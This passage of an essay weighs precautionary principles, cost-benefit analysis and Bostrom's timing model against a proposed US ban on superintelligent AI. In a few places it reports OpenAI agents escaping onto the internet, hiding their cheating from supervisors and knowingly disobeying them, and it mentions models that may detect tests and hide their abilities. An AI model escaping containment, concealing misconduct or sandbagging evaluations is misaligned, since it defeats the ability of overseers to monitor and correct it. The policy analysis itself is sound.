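Proposals to ban superintelligent AI rest partly on worst-case reasoning. In December Sanders told the Senate that AI is a product that experts warn "could potentially wipe out all of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He has also compared the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and a global pandemic. These claims are about what could happen and include no estimate of how likely it is.

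Sanders and Casar mostly argue, however, that companies are already losing control. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Sanders and Casar also cite promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. A strict believer in maximin would need none of this evidence, because the mere possibility of extinction would be enough to justify a ban.

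The bill's endorsers reason in different ways. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games. This is close to maximin, since he would give up a wonderful outcome to avoid a terrible one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) also predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone who believes that does not need maximin to support a ban, because ordinary expected value also favours one when disaster is more likely than not.

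The campaigner Andrea Miotti, who also supports a ban, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now rather than wait for another warning shot. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares these fears, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to choose basic principles for a society. He did not think people should follow it everywhere. As the law professor Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains, Rawls thought it made sense under three conditions:

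1. The people choosing cannot give usable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care very little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls considered the argument strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. The situation is then like a bet in which you could lose everything and could not win anything you much want.

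In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions, arguing that when they hold, governments should take precautions against the worst case. He illustrates this with a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because its worst outcome is only a slap and the extra $50 from A isn't worth the risk of being shot. But if you knew that the chance of getting shot was one in 10 million, and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, A might well be better. The argument for maximin therefore depends on not knowing the odds.

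Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could defeat any proposal by imagining a disaster, as the German judges feared in the collider case. Sunstein finds this requirement puzzling because officials who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic have already judged its probability to be low. Gardiner's best answer is that people can sometimes tell that a danger is trivial even when they cannot put numbers on the others. Courts make similar judgments when they distinguish supported risks from conjecture.

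### Testing AI against the conditions

AI roughly meets the condition that probabilities are unknown, at least for loss of control, because experts' estimates differ so widely. But Sunstein points out that uncertainty often has limits. Pure uncertainty, where any probability is as defensible as any other, is rare. If experts agreed that the chance of catastrophe was between 1 and 5 percent, a regulator could do a break-even analysis at each end of the range and might get the same answer.

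The threat is also realistic enough to consider. The Center for AI Safety's statement supports this, as do tests in which models acted against real people, though the tests cover only the early steps towards a loss of control.

People could hardly accept human extinction. But maximin requires comparing the worst outcomes of all the options, including a ban. Suppose the United States bans superintelligence and another country builds a superintelligent system that kills everyone. The worst case is then the same with or without the ban, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A maximin argument for a national ban therefore needs the further claim that other countries would stop too. The sponsors seem aware of this, since their bill directs the government to seek international agreements and Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent.

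People disagree most about the condition that there is little to gain. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and even Casar is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Gardiner's treatment of climate change suggests a reply. He thought the condition held there because cutting emissions would be expensive but manageable, especially compared with the possible damage. Likewise, people living under a ban on superintelligence would keep their present wealth and medicine, and scientists could still use specialised AI to look for drugs.

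That might satisfy someone healthy and comfortable, but someone dying of a cancer that a superintelligence might cure has much to gain above the safe minimum. If "little to gain" means "little compared with the disaster", officials also have to weigh the best outcomes against the worst, which maximin alone does not involve. Officials willing to do that could instead use Farber's weighted average of the two.

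The condition also applies differently to different parts of the bill. Banning systems that could overthrow humanity would sacrifice only the benefits that require such a system. The ban on precursor traits would take away tools that people already use, which makes that ban much harder to defend with Rawls's argument.

### Sunstein's graded principle

Sunstein developed an alternative in earlier work, which he calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. It comes in several strengths, so a government doesn't have to choose between ignoring a disaster and eliminating it at any price. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion:

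| Strength of precaution | When it is appropriate | What a government might pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count unlikely disasters at their full expected value | Officials can estimate the probability | Up to $1 billion |
| Buy a margin of safety | Officials can estimate the probability, and people want extra protection against extreme loss | More than $1 billion, for example $3 billion |
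| Eliminate the worst case | Officials cannot estimate the probability, and elimination does not cost too much | The principle gives no figure |

Even the mildest version would change policy, because people tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced. It also includes knock-on losses, such as the economic damage when frightened people stop travelling. The margin of safety works like home insurance. A family may sensibly pay $1,500 a year to insure against an expected loss of $1,000, since losing the house would ruin them.

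In his 2024 article, Sunstein concentrates on the strongest version. He rejects economists' common objection that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. The objection assumes that people know the odds and ignore them, but the argument for maximin applies when they don't know the odds. The objection does work if the range of possible probabilities is narrow and low. If everyone agreed that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, a rule that still required eliminating it at any cost would be hard to defend.

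He takes three other objections more seriously. The first is that precautions can themselves impose grave risks and burdens. To eliminate the worst possible pandemic, a government might have to keep people at home indefinitely. The second is that precautions can prevent what he calls "miracles", extremely good outcomes that are as hard to predict as the catastrophes. The third is that precautions can create new dangers of unknown probability. A ban on superintelligence might push the research into secret military laboratories, and nobody can say how likely that is or how it would end.

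Societies also have limited money to spend on preventing harm. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still very bad harms, some of them 90 percent likely. If it spends everything it has on eliminating the first catastrophe, it cannot protect itself from the other 19 or from the lesser harms, even the very likely ones. A finance ministry has to divide its budget among all these risks, a problem that people who campaign against one catastrophe rarely face.

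Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, in which officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would lose by eliminating it. If a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and might at worst lose $10 million, banning it would be foolish, even though maximin recommends a ban. This approach works well when the potential gains are much larger than the potential losses, or the reverse. It is less decisive for superintelligence, where optimists expect cures for most diseases and pessimists expect extinction.

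Despite these objections, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He is willing to accept excessive precautions as a result. He objects to following maximin automatically and leaves the hardest cases to judgment.

### Taleb on ruin

The writer and risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues offered a stronger defence of precaution in 2014. They distinguish ordinary losses from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A shop that loses money one month can make it back the next, so its owner can sensibly think about averages. But if one month's loss could close the shop for good, the owner can't rely on the average, because the shop may not survive long enough to earn it.

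Small risks of ruin also add up when people keep taking them. Suppose developers release ten advanced AI systems a year, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving *n* systems is:

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

The risk of extinction is about 1 percent in the first year, 39 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a century. An official who approved each system separately, reasoning that 1 in 1,000 is a small risk, would probably cause human extinction.

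This is a good answer to Sunstein's point about lost benefits, because benefits end too if everyone dies. But it assumes that the risk per system stays the same. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and safety research halved it every year, the total would never exceed 2 percent. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to insist that the risk keeps falling, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. Humanity also faces repeated risks from pandemics and nuclear war, so if superintelligence would reduce those, refusing to build it would not avoid ruin either.

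Taleb and his colleagues limit their principle to irreversible harms that could spread across the world. They thought genetically modified crops qualified but nuclear power did not, because the damage from a nuclear accident is mostly local. Sunstein remarks that the old arguments against modified crops now look badly out of date. They could reply, in a passage he quotes, that a lack of observed harm "does not show absence of hidden risks". That is true of every technology, so to single one out they need a plausible way for its harm to spread everywhere. Software that can copy itself and break into other computers is a better candidate than modified crops.

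### McGinnis and the argument from international law

The law professor John McGinnis opposes regulating AI now to guard against an existential threat. He argues that nobody knows what form the threat would take, so regulators cannot tell which rules would reduce it. He also argues that restrictions would delay AI that could help with other dangers and give an advantage to rival countries that ignored the restrictions.

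The tests of 2026 have weakened his argument about ignorance, because regulators can now see some of the dangerous abilities, such as breaking into hardened networks, and can write rules about them. His point about rivals is much stronger. Cappelletti reports that the prospect of China continuing while the United States slows down has been one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions, and President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. But if no one could control superintelligence, the country that built it first would not win, so rivalry is at least as good a reason for an agreement as for a race, provided that governments could verify the agreement. Verification is easier because very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, although better algorithms will let developers do more with smaller ones.

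Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion from McGinnis. They argue that international law already obliges states to take regulatory action to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and helps define what the right to life in human rights treaties requires.

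It is not clear that the precautionary principle is part of customary law. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea saw only a trend in that direction, and the American judge in the collider case found that the United States had never adopted the principle. Druzin and colleagues also start from general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which would not be enough for the EU courts. Even if their argument succeeds, it shows that states must regulate superintelligence, not that they must ban it, and a state could try to meet that duty with testing and licensing.

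### Waiting and monitoring

A ban and permission to proceed are not the only choices. In a working paper from Lancaster University, Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, adapts signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. A regulator can make two mistakes: stopping a technology that is safe, or allowing one that is dangerous. Its decision depends on:

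ratio = expected cost of wrongly stopping ÷ expected cost of wrongly allowing

The regulator should stop the technology at once if the ratio is small enough and let it proceed if the ratio is large enough. For ratios in between, the amber range, the best policy is to wait and monitor.

Suppose a new AI system has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and blocking it would forgo $1 trillion in benefits if it is safe. The expected cost of wrongly blocking it is 99 percent of $1 trillion, or $990 billion. If the danger is a $10 trillion disaster, the expected cost of wrongly allowing it is $100 billion. The ratio of the first cost to the second is about 10, so the regulator would lean towards allowing the system. If the danger is human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, the expected cost of wrongly allowing it is $800 trillion and the ratio is about 0.001, so the regulator would lean towards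 blocking it.

The size of the amber range, where it is worth waiting for test results, depends partly on how well scientists can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. Better tests widen the range. If the tests cannot tell them apart at all, the range disappears, and the regulator should stop the technology if the ratio is below 1 and allow it if the ratio is above 1. Kaivanto uses this to explain why opinion polarises when people stop trusting the science. Each group then relies on its own view of the costs, and one demands a ban while another demands complete freedom.

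Kaivanto suggests a regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale that officials watch closely. The limits reduce the harm a wrong decision could do, so the project can start in the amber range, and the regulator learns about the ratio as the trial proceeds.

This approach is sensible for most AI products but risky for the systems the ban would cover. A sandbox limits the damage only if the system stays inside it, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July 2026. Waiting also works only if warnings arrive in time to act on them. Anyone who expects an advanced system to behave well until people can no longer stop it will consider the amber range the most dangerous.

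Kaivanto's model requires costs that can be compared with each other, so it cannot represent people who refuse to trade any chance of extinction for any amount of money. Strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out such trades for human survival, and some strong defences of innovation do much the same for technological progress. People who hold either view therefore cannot say how large a gain or how small a risk would change their minds.

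### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Nick Bostrom's earlier count of future lives suggested spending almost anything to avoid extinction, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He argues that, since all of them will die of something, launching superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal illness than playing Russian roulette.

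In the simplest version, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it might cure ageing, and they could then live about 1,400 years, which is roughly how long someone would last if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching gives a longer expected life when:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

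This holds for any *p* below about 97 percent. It is the most direct challenge to the claim that people have little to gain above the safe minimum.

The more useful question is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year and would miss the benefits. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today, so launching now gives each person an 80 percent chance of the long life. If another year of research would cut the risk to 18 percent, waiting raises that chance to 99.25% × 82%, or about 81.4 percent. If the research would cut the risk only to 19.5 percent, waiting lowers the chance to 79.9 percent, and launching now is slightly better. As a rule of thumb, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year removes more than about two-thirds of a percentage point of risk.

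Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn fastest at that stage, because they could study the actual system. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead stop developers well before they had such a system.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence doubled people's remaining lives to 80 years, launching it would increase life expectancy only if the risk were below 50 percent. If it added ten years, the limit would be 20 percent. Many people would also not value a thousand extra years 25 times as much as 40, and Bostrom shows that the answer changes when each added year counts for less.

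The calculation also omits future generations. Counting them would favour a much longer wait, since a delay of a few decades is a tiny loss to humanity over millions of years and even a small cut in extinction risk saves enormous numbers of lives. A patient can also refuse surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, including healthy children who would have had 80 years without it.

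### A five-year halt under the three tests

Suppose a legislature forbids new training runs above 10^26 operations for five years. Existing models stay in use, and scientists review the halt every year.

A European court reviewing the halt for proportionality would accept public safety as a legitimate aim, and would find the halt suitable if it contributed to that aim at all. The developers' best argument against suitability would be that smaller training runs are becoming just as dangerous, or that the work would move abroad. If evidence showed both happening on a large scale, the halt might contribute nothing.

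To decide whether the halt is necessary, the court would compare it with compulsory testing. The answer would depend on whether tests reliably find dangerous models. If they do, testing protects people about as well and is far less restrictive, so the halt should fail. If models can recognise a test and hide what they can do, testing is not an equal substitute. The government could cite evaluators' reports that models often detect signs of a test, but a model can do that without hiding its abilities.

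In the final weighing, a halt counts as a serious restriction, so under Alexy's formula, with the weights used earlier, it passes only if the evidence makes the claim of catastrophe at least plausible. The time limit, the annual review and the continued use of existing models would help the government's case, much as the antibiotic ban's provisional status did. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have none of these advantages.

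The precautionary principle gives different results depending on which version officials apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the outcome depends on whether officials first obtained a scientific assessment and examined the costs, so a government that skipped either could lose even if the danger was real. Under a strong version, the halt would be compulsory and would continue after five years unless developers could prove that larger models were safe. Under maximin, the outcome would depend on whether other countries joined, for the reason given above.

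An American cost-benefit analyst needs numbers, and the costs here are invented. Say that the halt costs $500 billion a year in lost output, and that the delayed models would have saved 100,000 American lives a year through better medicine. At $10 million a life, those deaths cost $1 trillion a year, twice as much as the lost output. Over five years the total is $7.5 trillion. The deaths of all Americans would cost $3.4 quadrillion, so, ignoring discounting, the halt breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by:

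$7.5 trillion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.22 percentage points

A halt might also postpone a disaster without preventing it, which would still have some value. If the average American has 40 years left to live, a five-year delay would preserve an eighth of the years that extinction would take away. Delaying a 1 percent risk by five years is therefore worth about as much as reducing it by 0.125 percentage points.

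| Extinction risk from AI over the decade without a halt | Share of the risk that the halt must remove | Would postponing it for five years be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, spread evenly) | More than all of it | No |
| 1% (Ord, spread evenly) | 22% | No |
| 10% (Hubinger's lower limit) | 2.2% | Yes |

On the superforecasters' estimate, the halt fails whatever it achieves. On Hubinger's, it passes even if researchers learn nothing in five years, so long as it delays the danger. In the middle row, the result depends on what happens during the halt. If half of the 1 percent risk comes from countries that keep training, the halt has to remove 44 percent of the other half. If developers stockpile chips and then jump to much larger models when the halt ends, the risk could be higher afterwards than before. And if safety researchers can make real progress only by studying more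 capable models, as Bostrom suspects, a halt at today's scale would keep them from doing so for five years.
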